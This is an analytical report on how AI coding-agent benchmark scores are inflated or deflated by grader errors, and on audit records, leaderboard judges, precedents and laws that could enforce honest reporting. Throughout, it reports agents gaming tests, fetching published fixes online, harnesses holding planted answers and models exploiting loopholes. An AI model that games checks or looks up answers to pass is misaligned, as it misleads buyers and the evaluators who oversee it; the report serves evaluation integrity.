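Anthropic's Terminal-Bench entry gives enough detail for a reader to calculate that Fable 5.1 passed about 552 of 990 runs and that chance alone could move the score by up to 4 points either way. It also shows that the harness is Anthropic's own product and that a rival's result came from a different one. OpenAI's entry omits both the number of runs and the harness, so readers can't work out any of this from it.

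Audited success can't be calculated in either case because it depends on the grader's two error rates, $f$ and $m$, which the companies don't publish. If a third of Fable 5.1's passes were false and all its fails were genuine, audited success would be 37.2%. If all its passes were genuine and a fifth of its fails were actually successes, it would be 64.6%. Both scenarios are fairly extreme for a recently built benchmark, but nothing in the entry rules them out, and the range between them is several times wider than the published margin of error.

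Readers can check some other claims in launch posts much more thoroughly. OpenAI released proofs of two results on the gaps between prime numbers, along with supporting material and an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took the model 30 hours. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a false pass is very unlikely. But these are selected successes, and without the number of failed attempts, a buyer can't tell how often the model would succeed on their own task.

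## Which reporting rule is best, and what speaks against it?

The best rule is to publish a short audit record beside each headline score. The record would list false passes and false fails separately and allow "not audited" as an entry. Printing audited success as a second number would be simpler, but a publisher can close the gap between the two numbers without making the grader more accurate. Better benchmarks and sealed test environments prevent some errors, but readers still need to know which benchmark version and test restrictions produced a score.

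### Ganhotra's audit trail

The fullest recent proposal comes from Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay that the magazine *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication. Ganhotra argues for one norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail is a record that accompanies the score wherever it appears, and it should cover:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
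- which interface details the tests require without telling the agent
- what the publisher did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

The argument starts from how buyers use scores. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The director never learns that the model may have been trained on some of the tasks, that some tests checked for requirements the tasks didn't state, or that OpenAI no longer trusts the benchmark for leading models.

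OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that the developers know enough to footnote their scores but keep reporting them. Private benchmarks are even harder to judge. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on its internal Expert-SWE test, but it gave no results for other companies' models and didn't say what the tasks are or who checked them. Ganhotra wants the same audit trail for such tests.

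SWE-Bench Pro illustrates why the second score matters. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks broken, which left 482 sound ones. The leading model passed about 587 of the 731, so its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 70% (338 tasks), if it passed every broken task, to 100%. Readers can't narrow that range because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish the labels for individual tasks. It did release its reviewers' annotations with SWE-bench Verified in 2024, so anyone could build a stricter or looser subset of that benchmark.

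A publisher who chooses the cleaner subset after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the score they want. The leader's score on SWE-bench Verified differed by almost seven points depending on whether Wang and colleagues also dropped the tasks with minor faults. The benchmark's maintainers should therefore fix the subset in advance. Even then, the score on that subset isn't audited success. Leaving out faulty tasks removes many false fails, but an agent that looked up the published fix for a sound task still gets credit for solving it.

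Catching those passes requires transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release them by default, with restricted access where necessary. Transcripts also let people look for shortcuts that nobody knew about when the score was published. SWE-bench hosts logs of leaderboard submissions, and NIST reports that community members used them to assess how the repository-history loophole affected older results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had run it with access.

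One item on Ganhotra's list, the trail, could backfire. If it names hidden requirements such as `get_annotation`, agents can look them up and future models can learn them in training. But maintainers who know a requirement well enough to publish it can repair the task by adding that requirement to the instructions.

### Two figures for every headline result

The main argument for printing pass rate and audited success side by side is that people are more likely to keep a second figure than a footnote when they copy a score into a slide. Jain did something close to this for Cursor, giving each model a standard score and a strict one. One model's two scores were 74.7% and 54.0%, and readers can see that the gap needs explaining without opening a transcript. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to demanding such a rule, since they want transcript analysis to be expected for every model release,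 though they don't prescribe a second number.

The second number can mean several things. For Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, it would be about 32% if auditors rejected every pass with a retrieved fix and 73% if the evaluator reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. If the rule required only two figures, a publisher would choose the 73%. That might be the right choice, but readers would need to know which measure it was.

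### Fixing the benchmark or sealing the environment

Some researchers would rather fix the benchmark than report audited success alongside the pass rate. One repair makes every later result more reliable, and small teams that run the benchmark benefit without auditing anything themselves. Replacing a benchmark is riskier, since the new one may have the same faults, as SWE-Bench Pro did.

Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describes a more careful replacement. Practising engineers wrote its 100 coding tasks for 87 open-source projects. Before release, the grader had to give each reference solution full marks and give zero to both the untouched code and a change with no effect. Nearly half the tasks also include control patches, either alternative solutions or lazy or adversarial attempts, which the grader must classify correctly. These controls can expose both false passes and false fails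 before any agent runs. They are especially useful here because Pigott selected final tasks that were hard for current models, which can also favour broken tasks.

Pigott released 24 tasks with their environments, graders and results, and kept 76 private to limit contamination. Outsiders can examine about a quarter of the benchmark and have to trust that the rest is similar.

Sealing the environment removes the need to judge whether an agent that looked up the answer could have solved the task without it. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. But in its cybersecurity tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites, because it had seen agents use the web legitimately, for example to consult documentation or a database of factored numbers for a cryptography puzzle.

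Other evaluators let agents search the web but don't publish the answers. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), for example, agents assess whether known vulnerabilities in software components are exploitable, and their answers are compared with labels that security experts wrote by hand. An agent might still find somebody's analysis of the same vulnerability online.

A well-sealed environment can still contain clues. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the test machine's copy of the program was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved it and searched for the solution. Blocking the web would have stopped the search but left the clue in place. Sealing also doesn't correct faulty tests or stop the model from using fixes it remembers from training.

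### Auditing only the scores that support a decision

Audits are expensive, which is a reason to reserve them for scores that matter. OpenAI writes that accurate measurement is important for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Kirgis and colleagues write that the burden of proof depends on the purpose. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, but a claim about how some behaviour affects success needs a reviewer whose errors are well understood.

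But publishers don't control what people do with a score. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. If that is typical, nearly every launch score supports somebody's purchase, and the rule exempts little beyond research papers and obscure benchmarks. The idea works better as a guide to how thorough an audit should be. A developer that cites a score as evidence that a model is safe to release should check more runs than one that only prints it in a launch post.

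### Objections

Ganhotra's essay appeared in mid-November, and no one seems to have published a reply. Many of the published objections come from people who favour audits and raise the doubts to answer them.

The burden would be greatest for small teams, since checking one result by hand can take more than a working week. Some alternatives take less work. The narrow checks in *TensorBench* were enough to warn readers about two agents' pass rates, though they didn't produce an audited success rate. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't share all their transcripts share a representative subset, or at least their configuration and review method. A rule could accept any of these as long as the publisher states which one applies. This would still be somewhat unfair to small teams, because a result marked "not audited" will look worse than a large company's audited one even when the small team's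 score is sounder.

Reviewers' verdicts are subjective, but so are those of many graders. The pylint tests, for example, consistently require the function name that one programmer chose. An audit can at least measure how much its reviewers disagree. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers examined 150 runs that graders had marked as failures and classified each as an agent failure, a grader error, a broken task or a case with insufficient evidence. Two groups of people labelled the same runs without seeing each other's labels or those of the two model judges. Other audits should also include an "insufficient evidence" option, because without it reviewers who can't tell have to guess, and the audit then reports their guesses as findings.

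The objection that audits aren't comparable across publishers is harder to answer. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes the same task audit with several reviewer models, before and after they received summaries of the agents' runs. With the summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash identified 66.7% of known faults exactly, up from 45.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. Two publishers could follow identical instructions and report different gaps because they used different reviewers.

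Pass rates have a similar problem. Marie observes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that someone going only by the scores companies published in early September might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far better than Fable 5.1. That is a reason to distrust both kinds of figure, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a ranking. Audited success figures from different publishers shouldn't be used to rank agents whose results are close. A leaderboard's operators can avoid this problem by auditing every entry themselves with the same reviewers.

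False precision is easier to deal with. METR published the 71-hour time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its very wide interval and two other results, without which the figure would have been badly misleading. Most audits will produce less extreme results, for which an interval and rounding to whole points should be enough.

Published transcripts can leak solutions into training data, and they may contain trade secrets or private information. Kirgis and colleagues expect many developers to resist publication for these reasons, and propose redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators. But redaction can make audits less effective. In one benchmark audit that Mohl and colleagues describe, adding full transcripts raised the share of known faults that a model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another benchmark, where only summaries were available, the benefit was inconsistent. The risk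 of leaks is lower for tasks from old GitHub issues, because the fixes are already public. For a benchmark like Pigott's, publishers could release transcripts for the 24 public tasks and restrict the others.

Developers who audit themselves have an interest in the outcome, but they sometimes catch errors in their own favour. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a training run of its Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Staff were suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found an exploit. But a jump that large is hard to miss. An inflation of three points would look like ordinary progress, so a developer would have little reason to investigate it.

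Outside auditors often depend on the developer too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the result as formal oversight. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off. An audit record should name the auditor and state who paid and who could change the text, although neither arrangement means the findings are wrong. Auditing a random sample of both passes and fails would also stop a developer from looking only for errors that lowered its score.

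A broader objection is that even a correct score may not show how well an agent does other work. The position paper *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* reports that rankings on popular coding benchmarks often did not carry over to a new set of tasks based on Django. An audit of SWE-bench runs could not have revealed this, because it checks whether an agent fixed those particular bugs. Buyers who want to know about other work need other tests.

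### Why a gap figure is not enough

False passes and false fails cancel out, so a publisher can shrink the gap by auditing the failed runs more generously. In the 1,000-run example, reversing another 45 fails would bring the gap to zero, even though the auditors would then have counted 210 grader errors instead of 165. Reporting false passes and false fails separately would make this obvious.

False passes are the greater concern for companies that deploy the agent, and false fails for evaluators looking for dangerous abilities. Those evaluators should also know why the true fails occurred. Mohl and colleagues mention a review of 6,390 transcripts in which one model had refused roughly 30% of the tasks. Those refusals are true fails, but they don't show that the model was unable to do the tasks.

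### A specimen entry

Papers can omit even basic facts about a benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores papers on what they state about their methods. The original SWE-bench paper did surprisingly badly, partly because it gives no release tag for the benchmark or version number for the grader. A model card entry could include both along with the audit. The entry below uses the 1,000-run example, and all its details are invented.

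| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | ExampleBench 2.1, grader version 2.1.3, 200 tasks |
| Runs | 1,000 (five per task); unfinished runs count as fails |
| Harness | Developer's own, version 4.0, limit of 300 turns |
| Environment | Package registries only; no later repository history |
| Rule for cheating | Passes that use a published solution or game the tests count as false passes, even if the prompt didn't forbid it |
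| Pass rate | 70% (700 runs) |
| Sample audited | 120 passes and 50 fails, chosen at random |
| Auditor | Two outside engineers, paid by the developer, with final say over the text |
| False passes | 18 of 120, or 15% (interval 9–21%): 7 gamed tests, 11 incomplete fixes |
| False fails | 10 of 50, or 20% (interval 10–30%) |
| Audited success | 65.5% (interval 60–71%), not corrected for auditor error |
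| Auditor error | Accepted 19 of 20 runs known to be good and 2 of 20 known to be bad |
| Contamination | Not tested |
| Transcripts | Public for 50 tasks, on request for the rest |

The rule for what counts as cheating needs its own line because evaluators define cheating differently. NIST, for instance, also counts conduct that breaks no rule stated in the prompt. The 95% intervals reflect only the random selection of runs to audit. They would be wider if they also covered how results vary from one set of 1,000 runs to another.

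The interval for audited success includes 70%, so this audit can't show that the pass rate is too high overall. It does show that the grader makes many mistakes, since at least 9% of passes and 10% of fails are wrong, according to the intervals. A publisher who reported only the gap between the pass rate and audited success could truthfully call it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The line on auditor error is the least familiar. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of answers an AI judge marks correct is generally a biased estimate of the true share unless the judge is perfect. The same holds for human reviewers. To measure the bias, an evaluator can mix in runs of known quality, much as Pigott tests graders with control patches. The auditors in the specimen accepted 95% of the good runs and 10% of the bad ones, and readers can use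 these rates to correct the audited success rate, as they would with an AI judge.

The auditors accepted 85% of the passes and 20% of the fails. After correction, an estimated 88% of the passes and 12% of the fails were good work. Over all 1,000 runs, the correction lowers the estimated number of grader errors from 165 to fewer than 120, but it lowers audited success only from 65.5% to 65.3%.

Twenty known runs of each kind are too few to correct the results reliably. If the auditors actually accept one bad run in five, the corrected share of good work among the fails is zero, and every apparent false fail could be the auditors' mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators using AI judges report the judge's error rates with intervals and state whether they corrected the score. When comparing models, evaluators should also check whether the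 judge is equally reliable on each.

Few people will read 14 lines, and a launch post has no room for them. The post could print "70% passed; in an audit of 170 runs, 15% of passes and 20% of fails were wrong" and link to the full entry. A team unable to audit its runs could fill in the lines on the benchmark, runs, harness, environment and pass rate, and write "not audited" in the others.

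## Who could enforce a reporting rule?

Benchmark operators have the most direct power over published agent results because they can exclude anyone who won't hand over transcripts from their leaderboards. Terminal-Bench already does this. But developers can publish their own scores in launch posts without anyone's permission, and neither the main conferences nor the AI laws now in force require them to check whether the passes behind an ordinary coding score were real. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading performance claims in advertising, but only after publication and one company at a time.

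### Terminal-Bench's entry conditions

After several teams' agents turned out to contain or fetch answers, Terminal-Bench's maintainers began requiring a transcript of every passing run submitted to the 2.0 leaderboard. An AI judge agent reviews all of those runs. If the model exploited a loophole, for instance by finding the solution online, that run scores zero and the rest of the entry stands. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about specific tasks, the maintainers remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the team may return. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The maintainers also promised to publish the judge so that teams can check their runs before uploading them.

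Of those teams, ForgeCode lost only the runs in which its agent had fetched a solution, while OpenBlock and QuantFlow lost their places on the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench invited QuantFlow to resubmit. OpenBlock had already broken a rule on version 1.0 by changing the time limits. It said it hadn't known this was cheating, and it submitted new scores under the correct limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) posted about the problem on 9 September, and by the next day OpenBlock's agent was back on the leaderboard in first place. A light penalty seems right for an honest mistake, but a team that cheats on purpose also risks little beyond embarrassment and a lost place.

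Entries for version 2.1 go through Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark. According to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the program checks that each task has at least five runs, that the time limits and computing resources are unchanged, and that the required transcripts are included. A language model then analyses the transcripts, and administrators review the entry before publishing it. Harbor makes the runs public at submission, and the submitter generally can't edit or delete them afterwards, even if an outsider finds something odd in a transcript.

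CAISI recommends much the same arrangement for benchmarks on which agents often break the rules, with a judge built into the scoring that marks rule-breaking runs as failures. Where rule-breaking is rare, it suggests that evaluators find and discard those runs by hand.

A judge with this much power needs a low false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent passes 83% of 445 runs and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its honest passes. The agent loses about 18 passes, or four percentage points, which is far more than the gap between the leading agents. Harbor hosts 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts for testing such judges. In 469 the harness cheated, in 373 the model exploited a loophole, four are refusals and 154 are clean. The set has enough cheating to test detection, but too few clean runs to measure false alarms well. A judge that wrongly flagged eight of the 154 could have a true false-alarm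 rate anywhere from about 3% to 10%, which makes the right to appeal important.

The judge also reads only passing runs, so it never corrects a run that was wrongly marked as a failure. The rules don't require the leaderboard to show how many passes the judge removed, so readers may see the corrected score without knowing how much it changed.

A leaderboard can't enforce a reporting rule on results that nobody submits to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both published Terminal-Bench scores from their own runs when they launched models in September 2026, and neither had to pass a leaderboard's judge first.

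SWE-bench's maintainers rely more on openness, publishing the logs that let outsiders recheck older results for the repository-history loophole. Terminal-Bench's judge checks for cheating before publication, but it will miss tricks nobody has thought of yet. Public transcripts help catch those later, if someone rereads them. Terminal-Bench now has both the judge and public transcripts, which is about as much as a benchmark's maintainers can reasonably do for results on their own leaderboard.

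### Auditors and rivals in older benchmarks

Makers of database systems had similar disputes in the 1980s, when each company ran its own speed tests and advertised the results. In 1988 a group of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), whose rules became much stricter than those of any agent leaderboard. An independent, TPC-certified auditor must approve a result before the company can publish it. The company must also release a full disclosure report, detailed enough for others to reproduce the test, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result.

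The TPC's members also agree to rules on advertising. In 2009 the TPC fined Oracle $10,000 for an advertisement that claimed a win on a TPC benchmark before Oracle had published a result to support it. The fine was trivial for a company of Oracle's size, but the ruling was public and competitors could quote it.

Database benchmarks had a problem similar to planted answers. In 1993 critics accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its benchmark score, and the TPC later banned such "benchmark specials". An agent harness that contains the solutions to a benchmark's tasks is an obvious case of a benchmark special, but a prompt tuned to one benchmark is a subtler case, and agent leaderboards would find it harder to decide how much of that tuning to allow.

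MLCommons, the association that runs the MLPerf benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, uses competitors as reviewers. Companies submit results in rounds, and before MLCommons publishes a round, the submitters can examine each other's results and code and file objections. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find faults, and they cost MLCommons very little. MLCommons also controls the use of results through its trademark. A company that advertises an MLPerf score from outside this process has to state that MLCommons hasn't verified it.

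That last rule is the closest existing precedent for a rule on agent scores in launch posts. A benchmark's maintainers could trademark its name and let anyone use it, provided they label unaudited scores. It is uncertain how well this would hold up, because trademark law usually lets a company refer truthfully to another company's product. MLPerf and the TPC can also use membership to enforce their rules, since hardware makers want to take part in the next round. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose much less by falling out with the maintainers of one coding benchmark, because there are dozens of others.

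Agents are also harder to audit than databases. A TPC auditor mostly checks that a system was configured as described, kept its data intact and ran at the stated speed. An auditor of agent runs has to decide whether a patch is a proper fix, and competent people disagree about that. Few developers would let a direct competitor review their transcripts, which reveal how a company prompts its model and how the model works through a task. A maintainer could instead let rivals nominate suspicious results and have an outsider read the transcripts.

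### Conferences, journals and the precedent from medicine

A conference can reject a paper, which is a serious penalty for an academic. NeurIPS, one of the two largest machine-learning conferences, makes authors complete a checklist. In 2025 it asked, among other things, whether they had described their experimental set-up, released data and code, and reported error bars. NeurIPS rejected papers that lacked a checklist without reading them, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a good reason. ICML, the other, encouraged authors to submit code and told them that reproducibility would count in the decision. *Nature* expected authors to give editors and reviewers, on request, any new code central to their claims.

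None of these rules required authors to say whether anyone had compared the grader's verdicts with what the agent did. An author could follow all of them and report a careful, reproducible pass rate even if a third of the passes were false. Error bars would make matters slightly worse, because they measure random variation and would make the inflated figure look more precise. A conference could easily add a question asking whether authors checked a random sample of passed and failed runs, and what they found. Reviewers couldn't verify most of the answers, but when an author answered "no", readers would at least know that the check hadn't been done.

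Medicine provides evidence of what journals can do when they act together. Drug companies used to run trials and publish the favourable ones. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit some of the leading medical journals, announced that its members would publish a new trial only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment from July 2005. Zarin, Tse and Ide reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the number of trials on the main US register rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714.

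Registration fell far short of solving the problem. In a 2009 *JAMA* study, Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials and found that investigators had adequately registered fewer than half. Among the 147 adequately registered trials, 31% showed a discrepancy between the outcomes in the register and those in the article. But the register allowed readers to find these discrepancies.

In 2007 the US Congress passed a law requiring results from many clinical trials to be posted within a year of completion. In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that 41% of 4,209 trials due to report had met the deadline. Officials could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not imposed any. The journals' rule had no legal force, but it changed behaviour within months because editors controlled publication, which investigators wanted. The comparison isn't exact, because the journals' rule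 required registration, which takes less work than reporting results and reveals less. Still, it is a reason to consider what an enforcer will do as well as the largest fine it could impose.

Someone evaluating an agent could likewise register the benchmark version, harness, number of attempts and audit method before starting. This would make it harder to improve the result afterwards by dropping tasks or choosing a more favorable scoring rule. Investigators can't run a medical trial in secret, because they need patients, hospitals and ethics committees. But a developer can privately run a coding benchmark in a weekend, for less than the price of a laptop, and see the score before registering the evaluation. Registration therefore suits expensive or independently run evaluations better than a developer's own coding evaluations.

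The larger difference is that drug companies need journals, because doctors read them and publication in a leading one helps sell the drug. AI developers announce their scores in launch posts and model cards, which are not peer reviewed, and customers can try the product the same day. Conferences could improve research papers and the benchmarks those papers introduce, but they have almost no control over the scores that most buyers see.

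### What laws in force require

Developers can't opt out of the law as they can opt out of peer review. So far, though, lawmakers have focused on catastrophic risk and left ordinary performance claims alone. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus that regulation of the most advanced models should require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's plan for testing a model for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them.

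The European Union goes furthest on evaluation evidence. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show they comply. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to rigorous evaluations of those risks, with results that are sound, reproducible and informative about real use. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as transcripts, from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

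Five transcripts won't reveal much on their own. If 10.5% of all runs are false passes, as in the worked example with 1,000 runs, five random transcripts have a 43% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer would still have to recognise it. The power to ask for more is more valuable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the reports go to the AI Office, not the public, and the chapter doesn't cover a coding score in a launch post unless the developer also uses it to assess a systemic risk.

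California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, one trained with a very large amount of computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

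According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both state laws tie catastrophic risk to deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident. An inflated bug-fixing score has little to do with harm on that scale, but a deflated cyberattack score could hide a model's ability to cause it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith. A developer might break that rule if it assured the public that its model couldn't carry out serious attacks, while knowing that broken tests had marked many of the model's successful attacks as failures. The state laws are therefore more likely to apply to false fails than to the false passes that worry most buyers.

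California's officials must still decide how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects their decisions to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Officials could, for example, ask for evidence of transcript review when a developer relies on a benchmark in its risk assessment, although the statute does not explicitly mention this.

The US government's most detailed advice on cheating in agent evaluations comes from CAISI. CAISI asks evaluators to share transcripts, or at least their methods, and asks benchmark developers to document what an agent may use, including internet access, and which rules belong in the prompt. Evaluators can ignore this advice without penalty, but it is specific enough that a regulator or buyer could require it.

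### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before the US Congress in the first week of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

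| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release | Covers advanced models only |
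| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give an enforcer the best view of the evidence, because government evaluators running tests inside the company would have the transcripts and wouldn't have to rely on the developer's summary. Its sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They were still asking experts for comments on the text in November, so they could still add a rule about how developers check a grader's verdicts. But the bill's purpose is safety, and its evaluators would have little reason to correct a score that only helps sell coding tools.

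The FRONTIER Act's public July 2026 text shows in more detail how such duties might apply to benchmark evidence. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details may have changed. The July version, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has three relevant provisions.

All frontier developers releasing a new model would have to publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Benchmark scores describe capabilities, so the capabilities section is the most natural place for an audit record. However, the requirement as written would let a developer fill that section with plain pass rates.

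Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly third-party audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor could look for evidence of transcript reviews only if the framework promised to review transcripts before relying on a score. Developers would therefore benefit from making vague promises unless the regulator set minimum contents for the frameworks, which the bill would let it do.

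The third provision concerns verifiers. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require that organisation to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use in order to get a licence. The regulator could grant the licence only if every element of the plan was adequate, and would have to withdraw it if the plan proved materially misleading or if progress in AI made the methods obsolete. An official who took this seriously would ask how often the verifier's graders are wrong. Judging by the published descriptions of the three proposals, this provision comes closest to a legal test of a grader's quality.

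Breaking the reporting or verification duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The July text also bars a compliance auditor and the developer it audits from having a financial interest in each other, though the developer may pay for the work. The bill would also require verifiers to disclose their funding. These rules address some worries about auditors depending on the companies they audit, but a verifier with five possible customers will still want to keep them.

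The bill's incident reports would almost never cover a model that cheats by looking up a published bug fix. Under the July text, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring causes a critical safety incident only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The bill would not cover many agent developers, because it defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a frontier model. ForgeCode and OpenBlock appeared on Terminal-Bench with agents built around a model. A company that only builds harnesses for other companies' models would have no duties under that definition, even if its scores were misleading.

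The White House has obtained voluntary pledges from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January and to aim for a review by an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the listed commitments mentions benchmark scores, but an auditor who examines how a company tests its models could hardly avoid asking whether the tests work.

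### The FTC and unsupported claims

Unlike the AI laws, section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to ordinary product claims. It forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC treats a performance claim as deceptive if it is false or misleading, or if the company lacked adequate evidence when making it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the product is bad, because a company can break the law by making a claim that might be true but that it hadn't properly tested.

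Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is the clearest example. It advertised the tool as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had no competent and reliable evidence for this claim. The underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but customers were submitting marketing copy. Testing showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

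The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 3–0. Under the order, Workado can make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and the company has reliable evidence for them at the time, the FTC announced. Workado must keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports each year for the next four years. The company settled without formally admitting wrongdoing, CyberScoop reported.

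Under the proposed order, Workado would also have to post a statement on a detector's web page within a day of making a claim about it, describing the evidence behind the claim. This is a small, legally binding version of a note beside a benchmark score. None of the order's nine provisions required Workado to pay anything, so the penalty for a first offence was mostly publicity, paperwork and the threat of heavier sanctions if it broke the order.

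An agent's benchmark score would make a harder case. If a developer advertises that its model scored 81% on a coding benchmark, and the benchmark's grader did pass 81% of the runs, the statement is literally true. The FTC would have to show that customers took it to mean something more, such as that the model fixes about four in five real software problems, and that the developer had no good evidence for that. The case would be much easier if the developer made the broader claim explicitly in its advertisement. In practice, the score would also be harder to defend if the developer's staff had read the transcripts and seen the model copying published fixes.

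Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a product it had tested or trained on one kind of material and sold for use on another. Many agent scores have a similar problem, since a benchmark of old bugs with published solutions differs from a customer's private code. But Workado made a claim about its product's accuracy in use, while AI developers usually name the benchmark and leave readers to infer how well the agent will work for them.

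It is also unclear how much evidence would satisfy the FTC. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), wrote that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about a model's testing and training. A developer with an honest audit record, including unfavorable results, would be in a good position whatever the standard becomes. Just labeling a result "pass rate, not audited" would reduce the risk of misleading anyone.

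The FTC's reach is roughly limited to advertising, so it would normally exclude academic papers that don't promote a product and most results from volunteers. FTC cases can also be slow. After the investigation, the Workado settlement took four months to go from announcement to final approval, and leading coding scores can be obsolete by then. An FTC case can discourage the next misleading claim, but it will rarely correct the current one in time to help a buyer.

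### Large buyers and outside evaluators

A bank or government department that plans to spend millions on coding agents can demand evidence that no regulator yet requires. It can ask for an audit record in the tender documents, request transcripts of a random sample of runs under a confidentiality agreement, and test each finalist on the buyer's own private tasks. A supplier that refuses immediately loses the sale. If the developer's answers become part of the contract, a false answer may also breach it. Governments buy so much that suppliers might adopt the government's audit form for all customers.

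Small customers have no such leverage, and a large buyer usually doesn't share what it learns. Its demands also cover only the products it considers, so scores in research papers or for models it never shortlists go unexamined.

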